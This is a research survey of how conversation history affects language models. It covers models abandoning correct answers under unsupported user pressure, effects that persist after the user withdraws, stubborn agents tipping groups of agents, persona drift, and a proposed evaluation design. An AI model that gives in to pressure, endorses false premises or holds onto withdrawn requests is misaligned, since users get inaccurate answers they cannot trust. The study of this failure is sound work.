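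A retraction gives the model new information and may also mention the unwanted answer again. Models don't always follow retractions. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) describes a user who asks a coding assistant to add an extra function called audit_log to every solution and later withdraws the request. Several turns later, the assistant still adds the function, occasionally next to a comment saying it has been removed.

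Arguing the other way corresponds to reversing the field. It measures something like the coercive field, but it can't show whether the model would have returned to its original answer without the opposing argument, because the model may just be yielding to the newest pressure.

Deleting the whole conversation history restores the original context, so the answer probabilities must return to their original values and the test can't detect hysteresis. Deleting only part of the history is more informative. If the experimenter removes the user's pushes but keeps the model's replies, any remaining shift in the probabilities must come from those replies.

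### Simple responders that leave a gap

A gap can easily arise. Suppose a user applies pressure at levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 over seven turns. One responder starts at zero and averages its previous state equally with each new input. When the pressure rises to 1, its state becomes (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, and when the pressure rises to 2, its state becomes (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25. Another responder takes the mean of all the inputs so far. For comparison, a bistable switch stays at 0 until the pressure reaches 3, jumps to 3, and returns to 0 only if the pressure falls to −1.

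| Pressure | Averages last state and new input | Mean of all turns | Bistable switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.13 | 1.50 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.06 | 1.60 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.53 | 1.50 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.77 | 1.29 | 3 |

The averaging responder ends at 0.77 and the running mean at 1.29. Neither has two stable states, because under constant pressure each approaches a single value from any starting point. A gap after the pressure ends therefore doesn't prove bistability.

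Loop area doesn't distinguish the two responders either. When the points on each branch are joined with straight lines, the area is 2.23 for the averaging responder and 2.24 for the running mean. The area also depends on the sweep, which is why *Non-Markovian Collective Motion from Self-Regulated Perceptual Dynamics* (Beuria, 2026) treats it as dependent on the test protocol.

*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) describes a language model agent with this kind of lag built in through an added variable for its emotional tone. The loop area was zero when the variable had no memory, 4.36 with simple persistence from one step to the next, and 21.19 with strong inertia added.

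Holding each level for longer shows that the averaging responder's loop comes from lag. If every level lasts five turns and the experimenter reads the state at the last of them, the responder ends at 0.03 and its loop area shrinks to 0.14. The running mean still ends at exactly 1.29, with an area of 2.24, because multiplying the turns at every level by five doesn't change the averages. The physicist's rule that a loop caused by lag closes in a slow sweep assumes that the lag has a fixed duration. The running mean's memory grows with the conversation, so its loop stays open at any sweep speed.

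A better test for a conversation is to keep the sweep the same and add neutral turns only at the end. After ten added turns at zero, the averaging responder is at 0.001, the running mean is at 0.53, and the switch is still at 3. The running mean needs 83 added turns to fall to 0.1, so in a short test its raised value could easily look permanent.

A gap that never fades can also come from a responder that adds up all the pressure it has received. It would finish the sweep at 9 and stay there, but it could just as well stay at 4 or 7. A small opposing push distinguishes this adder from the switch. If the user applies a pressure of −0.5 once and then returns to neutral messages, the adder drops to 8.5 and stays there, while the switch remains at 3. Each of the switch's two stable states should resist small pushes and give way to large ones.

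### Two stable states in groups of models

The clearest up-and-down sweep with language models was run on groups of them. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated 50 agents that all ran on the same model and each supported one of two opinions. At every step, the software picked a random agent, told it what the others supported, and asked for its choice. The agents had no memory of earlier steps.

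The probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed the equation

*P*(*m*) = ½ [tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)) + 1]

where *m* runs from −1 if everyone supports the second opinion to +1 if everyone supports the first, *β* is the tendency to follow the majority, and *h* is the model's own bias. Suppose *β* is 2 and there is no bias. If 98% of the group supports an opinion, an agent chooses it about 98% of the time, so the majority sustains itself. The same holds for the other opinion, which gives the group two stable states. If *β* is below 1, majorities of either kind dissolve.

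De Marzo and colleagues applied pressure by adding stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. They varied the number of these agents on each side, moving from strong support for one opinion to strong support for the other and back. With Google's Gemma 3 27B and a pair of opinions about gender self-identification and biological sex, the group's opinion followed different paths in the two directions, forming a wide loop. In a separate test, 35 stubborn agents tipped the group into a new state, and it stayed there after they left. When the opinions were about renewable energy and fossil fuels, the group returned to its original opinion even after 225 stubborn agents had joined and left.

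This contrast is good evidence for bistability, because the same equation predicted the tipping points across models and opinions. The paper's claim that small numbers of manipulative agents can tip a group fits its own example less well, since 35 of the 85 agents there were stubborn. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) also found hysteresis loops in groups of agents, across two models and two subjects. The loops were wider for less plausible claims.

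In these groups, the pressure disappears once the stubborn agents leave, because their opinions are no longer in anyone's prompt. Only the opinions of the agents they converted keep the group in its new state. In a chat, the model's own concessions could have a similar effect. Deleting the user's pushes while keeping those concessions would test whether the concessions are enough to sustain the answer the user pushed for.

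## What remains after a user withdraws pressure

Shnaidman tested how much a user's argument still affects a model's answer after the user withdraws it. The test covered seven open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. It used 500 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which covers harder academic material with up to ten options per question.

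### Three pushes and a reset

Before testing, Shnaidman randomly chose one wrong answer for each question, and the user pushed every model towards that answer. The user first said the answer "might be" right, then was "pretty sure", and finally called it "definitely" correct, without ever giving a reason. The model replied with an option letter after each push, so the conversation history contained its actual replies. The user then suggested ignoring the earlier preference, and after that asked the model to reset the conversation and answer from factual knowledge only.

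Shnaidman read the probability of each option's letter directly, so the results contain no sampling noise. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU-Pro, the average probability of the pushed answer was 0.091 in the clean context, 0.925 after the third push and 0.726 after the reset. The gap between the reset and the clean context, calculated from unrounded values, was 0.634. The reset undid only about a quarter of the increase caused by the pressure.

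| Model | TruthfulQA, after third push | TruthfulQA, residual gap | MMLU-Pro, after third push | MMLU-Pro, residual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.897 | 0.499 | 0.925 | 0.634 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.926 | 0.011 | 0.971 | 0.262 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.933 | 0.037 | 0.957 | 0.272 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.826 | 0.247 | 0.915 | 0.659 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.852 | −0.058 | 0.972 | 0.182 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.862 | 0.481 | 0.887 | 0.734 |
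| Gemma-2-9B | 0.239 | 0.009 | 0.675 | 0.274 |

How far a model gives in poorly predicts how well it recovers. Qwen2.5-7B gave in almost completely on both benchmarks, but its gap was 0.011 on TruthfulQA and 0.262 on MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro gap varied across questions. The pushed answer was more likely than in the clean context on only 52% of them, and it was the model's top choice on 35%. The reset seems to have worked on most questions and largely failed on the rest.

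A gap near zero doesn't guarantee recovery either. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B answered 70.0% of the questions correctly in the clean context and 66.6% after the reset. Its answers changed from right to wrong on 10.2% of the questions and from wrong to right on 6.8%. The gap misses this because it tracks only one wrong option, and increases on some questions cancel decreases on others. Shnaidman therefore also reports the share of a model's correct clean-context answers that became wrong after the reset. On TruthfulQA, this share was 14.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 84.6% for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

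The average gap was 0.43 on MMLU-Pro and 0.18 on TruthfulQA. One likely reason is that the models knew less about the MMLU-Pro questions, answering only 27% to 46% correctly in the clean context, and a model that doesn't know the answer is more likely to adopt the user's. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen2.5-7B also got wrong 39% of the MMLU-Pro questions it had answered correctly, and lucky guesses are unlikely to account for that many.

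### Nine ways to withdraw the pressure

Shnaidman compared the ordinary reset with eight other operations across seven models and two benchmarks, which make 14 model-benchmark pairs. A pair counts as recovered if the gap is within 0.025 of zero, accuracy is at most one point below accuracy in the clean context, and three similar limits hold for the other answer probabilities.

| Operation | What the model has in its context | Pairs recovered |
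|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reset | The whole argument and a request to ignore it | 2 of 14 |
| User retraction | The whole argument and the user's admission of being wrong | 2 of 14 |
| System reset | The whole argument and a system-level warning about unsupported claims | 2 of 14 |
| Self-verification | The whole argument and an instruction to check the facts internally | 3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary | A note that the conversation discussed some of the options | 11 of 14 |
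| Factual reconstruction | The question, its options and a note excluding the user's claims | 12 of 14 |
| Truncation | The question and the reset request | 14 of 14 |
| Deletion | The question alone | 14 of 14 |
| Trusted evidence | The whole argument and evidence for the correct answer | not counted |

Shnaidman concludes that verbal repairs are weak and that changing the context works. The weakness of verbal repairs is a real finding, at least for these models. But the success of changing the context is mostly built into the design, because deletion recreates the clean context word for word and truncation adds only the reset request to it.

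The summary and the reconstruction are also forms of deletion, because neither identifies the answer the user pushed for and so nothing in the context could draw the model back to it. The few pairs that failed must have failed because the new wording changed the answers in some other way. Even a small change could do this, since a pair fails if it loses more than five questions in 500. A summary that a model writes from the real conversation could do worse. The summaries in Lin and colleagues' experiment, for example, often presented open questions as settled.

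The self-verification result is also weak evidence about the effect of checking. The model was instructed to verify the answer internally but was scored on its next token, so it couldn't write out any reasoning. The test therefore can't show whether written reasoning would have helped.

The count of two for the ordinary reset is hard to reconcile with the published figures. Only two pairs have a gap within 0.025 of zero, and one of them, Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, breaks the accuracy limit, so only Gemma-2-9B on TruthfulQA passes. The count would be two if Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, which had a negative gap, had also counted as passing.

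A count of passes and failures also doesn't show how much the failures differ. On TruthfulQA, the reset undid 96% of the pressure's effect on Qwen2.5-14B, but this model-benchmark pair still failed to meet the limit. On MMLU-Pro, the reset undid only 7% of the effect on Gemma-2-2B.

With trusted evidence, average accuracy rose from 36.8% after an ordinary reset to 92.9%, although the whole argument was still in the context. Shnaidman built this evidence from the benchmark's own answers and presents the result as an upper bound. The models had averaged only about 50% in the clean context, so they were copying the supplied answer rather than returning to their own. The average gap was −0.055, which overshoots the baseline. The result does show that a clear statement of the facts could override the earlier pressure.

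### What the leftover influence consists of

Conversation length alone doesn't explain the gap. When Shnaidman replaced the pushes with neutral reminders to be factual, the average gap was −0.007, compared with 0.303 after pressure.

Merely mentioning the wrong answer explains more of the gap. In one control, the user remarked once that some people mention this answer, and the gap was 0.165, more than half the gap after three pushes. In another, the user correctly described the answer as unsupported or incorrect, which ought to make it less likely, and the gap was still 0.072. Shnaidman is right that a mention doesn't account for the whole effect, but the comparison doesn't separate insistence from repetition, because the user named the wrong answer three times when applying pressure and only once in the controls.

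In another control, the user pushed for the correct answer. After the reset, the average probability of that answer was 0.755, and that of the usual wrong answer was 0.053. Shnaidman uses this to rule out repeated confidence as the source of the harm. The result suggests that the effect of helpful pressure also survives a reset, because 0.755 is well above what we would expect from accuracy of about 50% in the clean context. The models seem to have kept favouring whatever answer the user had pushed for.

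Shnaidman also tested whether the pressure made the model favor the wrong answer's text or only its letter. After the pressure, Qwen2.5-1.5B was given the same options with their letters shuffled. It chose the text of the pushed answer on 54.8% of TruthfulQA questions and 59.8% of MMLU-Pro questions, which is good evidence that the influence follows the content.

The old letter may still have influenced the model. Shnaidman points out that the model chose it on 22.8% of TruthfulQA questions, close to a chance rate of 22.4%. But that rate assumes that choices are spread evenly over all the options, and the model chose the pushed text more than half the time. With four or five options, an even split of the remaining 45% would give each other letter 11% to 15%. On MMLU-Pro, the model chose the old letter 11.8% of the time, when an even split of the remainder would give it about 5%. Shuffling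 also reduced how often the model chose the pushed answer, from 73.0% to 54.8% on TruthfulQA and from 81.0% to 59.8% on MMLU-Pro, so the pull was strongest when the pushed text kept its old letter.

Shnaidman then took five pairs with large gaps and deleted the pushes one at a time, starting with the strongest.

| Pushes left in the context | Average residual gap |
|---|---|
| Weak, medium and strong | 0.462 |
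| Weak and medium | 0.408 |
| Weak | 0.278 |
| None | 0.001 |

Shnaidman emphasizes that the gap closes only when every push is removed. The escalation also added surprisingly little. A single message beginning "I think the answer might be" produced 60% of the full gap, even though the user later asked the model to ignore it. Because the deletions always started with the latest push, they can't show whether a push's effect comes from its strength, its position or simply the addition of another push.

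The largest open question is how much the model's own replies contribute. After the third push, most of the models gave the wrong answer a probability above 0.8, so the transcript usually included replies endorsing it. In the mention controls, the assistant's turn instead contained a promise to rely on facts. The extra gap after pressure could come from the user's insistence, from repetition or from the model's earlier agreement. Shnaidman acknowledges that the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the user's pressure from that of the model's tendency to stay consistent with itself.

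The experiment measures the effect that remains after the user withdraws pressure, but it doesn't trace a full hysteresis loop because the user never goes back down through the three levels of pressure. The test also ends at the reset, so it can't show whether the model is slow to return to its earlier behavior or has settled into a second stable state.

*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tests eight models and adds neutral turns after the pressure. It sorts the cases in which a model abandoned a correct answer by what it took to get the answer back. Some cases recovered only after neutral exchanges, as expected from a lag. Others recovered only in a fresh context, though a lag longer than the test would produce the same result. In a third group, the model could recognize the right answer in the old conversation but couldn't produce it unaided.

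The same work compares two versions of a conversation with equal numbers of turns and equal exposure to the false answer. One spread the pressure over the turns, and the other applied it all early. Spreading it out led to more false answers in all three models tested, so the timing of the pressure matters, not just the amount.

### When a retraction goes too far

When a user admits that a claim was wrong, the model gets evidence against that answer that it didn't have at the start. If it believes the user, it should end up giving the answer a slightly lower probability than it would in a clean context. A gap of zero between the two probabilities could mean that the user's admission has offset a remaining effect of the earlier pressure.

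Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, found that models often overcorrect when a user withdraws a statement. In their simplest task, the model has to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. The user says that candidate B has priority, so the model chooses B. The user then withdraws that statement. If B also has the highest score, the right answer is still B. Otherwise, it is the candidate with the highest score.

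Ten open-weight models all answered correctly before the retraction. Afterwards, their accuracy averaged 93.1% when the answer had to change and only 46.7% when it had to stay the same. Park and colleagues repeated the test on three existing sets of reasoning problems and also let the models write a short explanation before answering.

| Task | Accuracy before retraction | Answer should stay | Same, with written reasoning | Answer should change | Same, with written reasoning |
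|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0% | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| Tracking events (bAbI) | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| Logic (FOLIO) | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| Logic (ProofWriter) | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

On three of the four tasks, the models were worse at keeping a justified answer than at changing an unjustified one. Some of their written explanations suggest that they treated the withdrawal of a reason as the withdrawal of the conclusion. In these explanations, after a candidate lost priority, the model dropped it altogether and compared only the other two.

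Telling the models to review the remaining evidence helped only a little. In the five models tested this way, it raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the candidate task when the answer should stay, and by 3.2 points on average across the four tasks. Written reasoning helped much more, raising accuracy on the candidate task by 28 points. This makes the failure of silent self-verification in Shnaidman's experiment less surprising, and suggests that models that reason before they answer could recover better.

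If a model changes its answer back after a user withdraws pressure, it may have reconsidered the question, or it may drop any answer that a user disowns. An experimenter can distinguish these explanations only by testing cases in which the disowned answer is correct.

### Restoring a persona or an instruction

Researchers have also used reminders to correct a model that drifts from its character or instructions, and their experiments raise the same question of what counts as recovery.

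*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 57 real sessions of people working with coding agents. The researchers copied each session at several points and, in each copy, asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language is. A judge model rated from 0 to 3 how closely the answer matched the usual style of an assistant, which would be to deny having favorites. For the baseline, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length. On one session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real text than after the filler.

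This drift seems to come from having real work in the context, whatever the order of events. It is not path dependence, because shuffled text from the same session shifted the answers about as much as the session itself, and so did text from an unrelated session. The shift was also present from the earliest measurements and did not build up. Its measured size depends on the judge. With five judges, the average across all 57 Claude Sonnet 5 sessions ranged from −0.12 to +0.17.

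When a coding session grows too long, the software replaces older turns with a summary. Ding and colleagues looked at 169 such replacements and found that the drift changed by an average of −0.03 points, too little to count as a reset. The neutral summary in Shnaidman's experiment did work, but the two results are compatible because Shnaidman's summary left out the content that caused the problem, while a summary of a coding session is still text about coding.

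Ding and colleagues then inserted a short exchange before the question. It reminded the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and demonstrated a strictly formatted answer. As placebos, they used exchanges with the same structure on unrelated topics, such as converting kilometers to meters. The scores below are from ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.

| Inserted before the question | Average score (0 to 3) |
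|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo, note headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo, unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo, numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Reminder with demonstration | 2.91 |
| Reminder given twice, no demonstration | 2.99 |

The reminder had a larger effect than every placebo, but it contains the claim that the model has no preferences, and the test questions are about preferences. Like the trusted evidence, it supplies the answer. It also moved the score past the baseline. Claude Opus 4.1 had not drifted on the session tested, scoring 0.88 after filler and 0.93 after the real text, but the reminder raised its score to 2.77, so it gave this model a new style rather than restoring an old one.

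A fairer test uses tasks that the reminder doesn't mention. Ding and colleagues asked for output in four exact formats, such as a plain-text table with a fixed header. Claude Sonnet 5 got 82.1% right with no insertion, 90.2% after the reminder and 89.4% after the unit-conversion placebo, so any brief exchange with tidy answers seems to help about equally. The benefit was short-lived. Immediately after the exchange, the success rate was 95.0% with the reminder and 97.1% with the placebo, but 100 messages later it had fallen to 85.4% and 81.7%.

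In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested when to remind a model of its persona and what the reminder should say. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with ADHD, and four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6, even though the instruction to play this student stayed in the system prompt.

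Repeating the full persona slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. Sending these messages only when the ratings had shifted usually required more messages than a fixed schedule and worked no better.

The software removed each reminder from the context after one reply, a cleaner withdrawal than a user can achieve in an ordinary chat. The model's reply stayed in the context, but the reminder's effect didn't last. On the fixed schedule, ratings changed by less than one point on average between measurements separated by a reminder, and fell by about five points between measurements with no reminder between them. The second figure includes the steep drop at the start of the conversation, so it exaggerates the contrast. Even so, one reply in character was apparently not enough to keep the model in character.

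A third kind of message slowed the decline by 87%. Another model tailored it using the judges' ratings of 18 individual symptoms and a target for each. The same judges then rated the same symptoms, so part of the effect may come from fitting the message to the test. The ratings still fell, from 26.6 to 18.9.

In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) studied what happens when an instruction disappears and comes back. An agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, woke at intervals to handle automated messages. One day the agent began to treat Paul as someone else. The software had included Paul's persona in the system prompt only on the first turn of each session, so on later turns the model had the whole conversation but not the persona.

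Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault in 37 of 40 sessions without the persona and in none of 20 with it. The fault also depended on the recent conversation. Without the persona, it appeared in all ten sessions after a single automated message, but in none of 20 after an exchange in which a human talked with Paul. The conversation history could therefore substitute for the missing persona instruction, at least for one turn.

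In five conversations, Fraile Navarro supplied the persona, left it out for a turn and restored it. The agent answered as Paul again in all five, even though its confused reply from the turn without the persona was still in the transcript. This is close to a full return. But five conversations are few, and a long system prompt is a much stronger influence than a user's request to ignore something.

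Correcting the agent in conversation worked less well. Ordinary conversation resumed in only 13 of 37 affected sessions after the user pointed out the mistake, and even then the recovery was partial. When asked who was speaking, only 1 of 18 agents that seemed to have recovered answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 that had kept the persona. Fraile Navarro revised the scoring rules after raters disagreed, but the original rules give a similar contrast, 0 of 18 compared with 15 of 17. "Claude" is a reasonable answer for a model whose system prompt no longer mentions Paul. A model can therefore return to normal on one measure and not on another.

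### Recovery in current frontier models

The models in Shnaidman's experiment have at most 14 billion parameters and do not generate reasoning before they answer. Tests on newer and larger models have covered only parts of the question.

*SPINE* applies up to 25 turns of pressure, but it ends each conversation as soon as the model gives in. On questions with a false premise, GPT-5.6 Terra endorsed the premise in 65% of conversations, Claude Sonnet 5 in 74% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 97%. A few of these were errors in the first reply. For three frontier models with readable reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct fact in 50% to 83% of the cases where the model gave in. Such a model might easily return to the right answer once the user relents, because the fact was still present in its reasoning. But its earlier agreement would also remain in the transcript and could keep it endorsing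 the premise. *SPINE* ends the conversation too early to measure either effect.

Some models in *SPINE* returned to the correct position after a partial concession, and the more resistant models did so more often. The user was still pushing at that point, so these returns are a sign of resistance rather than of recovery after withdrawal.

Anthropic has tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview can change course partway through a sycophantic conversation. It gave each model part of a real conversation about personal guidance in which an earlier Claude model had been sycophantic, presented the earlier replies as the new model's own, and examined how the new model continued. It has also used real conversations that had already become concerning to test how its models handle users at risk. These histories are more natural than three scripted pushes. Without a clean-context baseline, however,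 a good continuation doesn't show that the history no longer affects the model.

An agent that has acted on a wrong answer must undo the effects of its actions as well as correct the answer. *SecondChance* (2026) places agents in 129 situations in which something has already gone wrong and distinguishes correcting the error from recovering completely. In one of its test environments, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 26% of the errors when given a repair plan but never completed a recovery. The best model overall, GPT-6.1-sol, completed 16% of recoveries unaided and 27% with a plan. However, 15 of the situations are provably impossible to repair and another 57 have no known solution, so even a perfect agent might recover in only 44% of them.

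## Designing a multi-turn test for history effects

One evaluation can measure order effects, hysteresis and recovery together if its conversations all end with the same question and are otherwise as similar as possible. The example below tests whether a user can push a model into a wrong answer about geography, and how much of the effect remains after the user stops pushing.

### The questions and the user's messages

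In each of 320 items, the model chooses which of two cities is further north, such as Rome or New York (Rome is, by about one degree). These questions have definite answers, and pairs with a smaller difference in latitude are generally harder. No city appears in two items, so a model that is wrong about Rome's latitude gets at most one item wrong because of it.

The experimenter first asks each question about 20 times in a clean context to see how often the model changes its answer. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* asked about each of 240 short moral stories 21 times in this way, and on most of them a model gave the same answer every time. The question set therefore needs enough choices between closely matched options, where the model's answers vary, or saturation (the model giving the same answer nearly every time) will hide the effects of history.

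Every user message ends with the same request to name the more northerly city. One sentence comes before the request and sets the level of pressure:

- Level 0: "I'm writing a quiz for Friday."
- Level 1: "I lean towards New York."
- Level 2: "I'm fairly sure it's New York."
- Level 3: "I'm certain it's New York."

These levels are provisional, because more confident wording doesn't always have a larger effect. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, a hesitant opinion moved Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts by 36 points, a fairly confident one by 14, and a certain one by 11. The experimenter should renumber the levels in order of their measured effect.

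The user's pushes contain no reasons. According to *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026), pressure shouldn't change a model's answer when the evidence stays the same, but opposite evidence should change it when the pressure stays the same. The paper tests both conditions by combining two opposing texts for each question with three levels of pressure. Its pressure consists of claims to authority, which can themselves be evidence, so the user in this example claims no expertise. In a separate evidence condition, the user quotes both latitudes from an atlas.

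### The arms and their comparisons

An arm is one version of the conversation, and the experimenter runs every item in every arm. The clean-context arm contains only a level 0 message with the question. In the other arms, the model first answers the question and then receives six user messages, replying to each. The experimenter records the probability of the pushed city in the last reply.

| Arm | Levels of the six messages | Compare with | Question |
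|---|---|---|---|
| Clean context | One level 0 message, no history | A second clean run | How much do answers vary by chance? |
| Neutral history | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | Clean context | Does a conversation without pressure change the answer? |
| Rising, mild | 0 0 0 0 0 1 | Neutral history | What does one mild push do? |
| Rising, peak | 0 0 0 1 2 3 | Neutral history | How far does the model give in? |
| Falling | 0 1 2 3 2 1 | Rising, mild | Does the answer to a mild push depend on earlier pressure? |
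| Silence | 1 2 3 2 1 0 | Clean context and neutral history | What remains when the user stops pushing? |
| Retraction | 1 2 3 2 1, then "I take back what I said about New York" | Silence | Does a retraction help more than dropping the subject? |
| Opposite pressure | 1 2 3 2 1, then "I lean towards Rome" | Silence | Does a small push the other way restore the answer? |
| Partial deletion | As in silence, with the pushes or the replies replaced | Silence | Which part of the history carries the influence? |

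Neutral messages fill the unused places so that every history has the same number of messages. The experimenter can then separate the effect of the pressure from the effect of having any conversation at all. Suppose the probability of New York is 20% in the clean context, 23% after the neutral history, and 38% after pressure followed by silence. The residual gap is 18 points, of which 3 come from having had a conversation and 15 from the pressure.

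The falling and rising arms both end with the same mild push, but the falling arm also contains four stronger or earlier pushes. A difference between the arms is hysteresis in the sense used here. It doesn't show whether the order of the pushes matters or only their total amount, or how long the effect lasts. Adding ten neutral messages to the silence arm would help measure the duration.

The opposite-pressure arm needs its own control, with five neutral messages followed by "I lean towards Rome". Otherwise, an experimenter can't tell whether the final message undid the earlier pressure or would have moved the model just as far without that pressure.

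Deleting the whole history recreates the clean context, so it checks only that the software works. Partial deletions are more informative. In one version, neutral sentences replace the pushes while the model's replies stay. In another, the pushes stay and the word "Noted" replaces each reply. A version that replaces both serves as the baseline. Suppose the pushed answer is 15 points more likely than in this baseline when pushes and replies are both present, 9 points with the replies alone and 4 with the pushes alone. The model's own concessions would then have more influence than the user's words. Shnaidman's experiment did not settle which of the two matters more. One weakness of this method is that a transcript with the pushes removed is unusual, because the model changes its answer for no visible reason.

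### Latin squares and washout

In the rising arm, the strength of a push and its position change together. A Latin square separates them by arranging the messages in a grid so that each appears once in every row and once in every column. The grid below shows the orders for the four levels.

| Order | First message | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
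| C | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The experimenter runs every item in all four orders and records the answer after each message. The average answer for each level then covers all four positions equally. In this square, each message also comes directly after each of the others exactly once. A simple rotation (0123, 1230, 2301, 3012) lacks this property, since level 3 directly follows level 2 in three of the four orders. Any effect of level 2 that carries over to the next answer would then count mostly as an effect of level 3.

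The same four conversations can also test for a pure order effect. After one more neutral message, they all contain the same user messages in different orders, so a difference in the last answer must come from the order. The test covers only four of the 24 possible orders, so it can miss some effects.

The order of the city names needs balancing too. In each arm, the question is "Rome or New York?" in half of the conversations and "New York or Rome?" in the other half, and the analysis averages the results from the two orders for each item.

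The arms themselves need no Latin square, because each one starts in a new context. In a crossover trial with human patients, each patient takes two treatments in turn, with a pause between them called a washout. Half of the patients start with each treatment. If the first drug is still working after the pause, it distorts the measurement of the second. A new context gives a language model a complete washout, because the transcript is its only memory.

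Some chat products carry information from one session to the next by saving notes about a user or searching past conversations, then adding what they find to the new context. An experimenter should turn these features off or use a developer interface that lacks them. To check whether information still carries over, the experimenter can ask the clean-context questions before the first pressured conversation and again after the last.

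A difference between these two runs could also come from a change in the service itself. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how fine-tuning changes a model's behavior and found that readings of the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash's response to identical prompts shifted by 29 points between collections, and the data had to be collected again. All the arms of an item should therefore run close together in time and in random order. If the clean contexts run in one week and the pressured ones in the next, a change in the service will look like an effect of pressure.

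### Scripted, live and replayed histories

In the design above, the user's messages are scripted and the model generates its own replies. Scripting the replies as well would give every model the same history, but that history could include replies a model would never give. For example, a script in which the model concedes at level 2 provides little information about a model that would never have conceded.

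Models may also treat turns scripted for them differently from their own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) replaced some of the assistant's turns in existing conversations and asked models to tell the replacements from the originals. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when the models were only asked to continue a conversation, they almost never mentioned the replacement. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a model took the scripted turns as its own just because its reply doesn't mention them.

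Scripted histories make some negative results hard to interpret. Kaplan put 100 scripted medical exchanges before each test question, written as though Qwen3.5-9B had given the answers. With reasoning on, the model was about as willing to seek power and resources after harmful advice as after correct advice. The comparison could detect a difference of 2.5 points. The history may have had no influence, or the model may have given little weight to advice it would not have written.

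Scripts seem safer when they resemble what the model would say. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* replaced a model's earlier answer with another of its own answers for the same side. Across 30 comparisons, the swap changed the effect of pressure by at most 4.6 points. Planting a bare verdict for the side the model rarely chose made more difference. Without pressure, models abandoned it 9 points more often than an answer they had given for that side themselves.

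*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) compared scripted with live conversations. The scores were generally close, and only 4 of 12 comparisons showed a significant difference, all in favor of the live version. This suggests that scripts, which are much cheaper, may be an adequate substitute. However, the study scored how well meaning survived translation, and a model's earlier replies may affect that much less than they affect its response to pressure.

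Live replies are realistic, but they can mislead the analyst. Suppose half of the items are easy, with 95% accuracy, and half are hard, with 55%. The model concedes under pressure on 10% of the easy items and 70% of the hard ones, and conceding has no effect on its later answers. Seven eighths of the conversations with a concession concern hard items, so their later accuracy is 60%. Three quarters of the conversations without one concern easy items, so their later accuracy is 85%. Conceding appears to lower later accuracy by 25 points, but the whole difference comes from item difficulty. The analyst can avoid this error by comparing whole arms, which all contain the same items, rather than sorting the conversations within an arm by what the model said.

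Replaying a live conversation with edited replies is a good compromise. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took 2,973 conversations in which a user revealed a task in pieces. They sent the same user messages again but replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a 0-to-1 scale. In a subset of 264 conversations, they also repeated the word until it matched the length of the original reply. The gain was 0.068 with the long replacement and 0.069 with the short one, so shortening the history doesn't explain the improvement. The method assumes that the user would have sent the same messages whatever the model replied, which is true in the geography test because the user's messages are fixed.

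### Choosing only the items that flipped

Measuring recovery only on the items where the model gave in under pressure produces apparent recovery even when the history has no effect. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each item correctly, whatever the history. In one run of the 320 items, it gets 256 right in the clean context. It then gets about 51 of these wrong under pressure, and about 41 of those right after the retraction. The measured flip rate would be 20% and the recovery rate 80%, although neither the pressure nor the retraction had any effect.

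This is regression to the mean. An unusual result is partly luck, and luck doesn't carry over to the next measurement. Regression to the mean can also create apparent harm. Items selected because the model got them right once have 100% accuracy in that run and only 80% in the next, so the answers used to choose the items can't also serve as the clean-context baseline.

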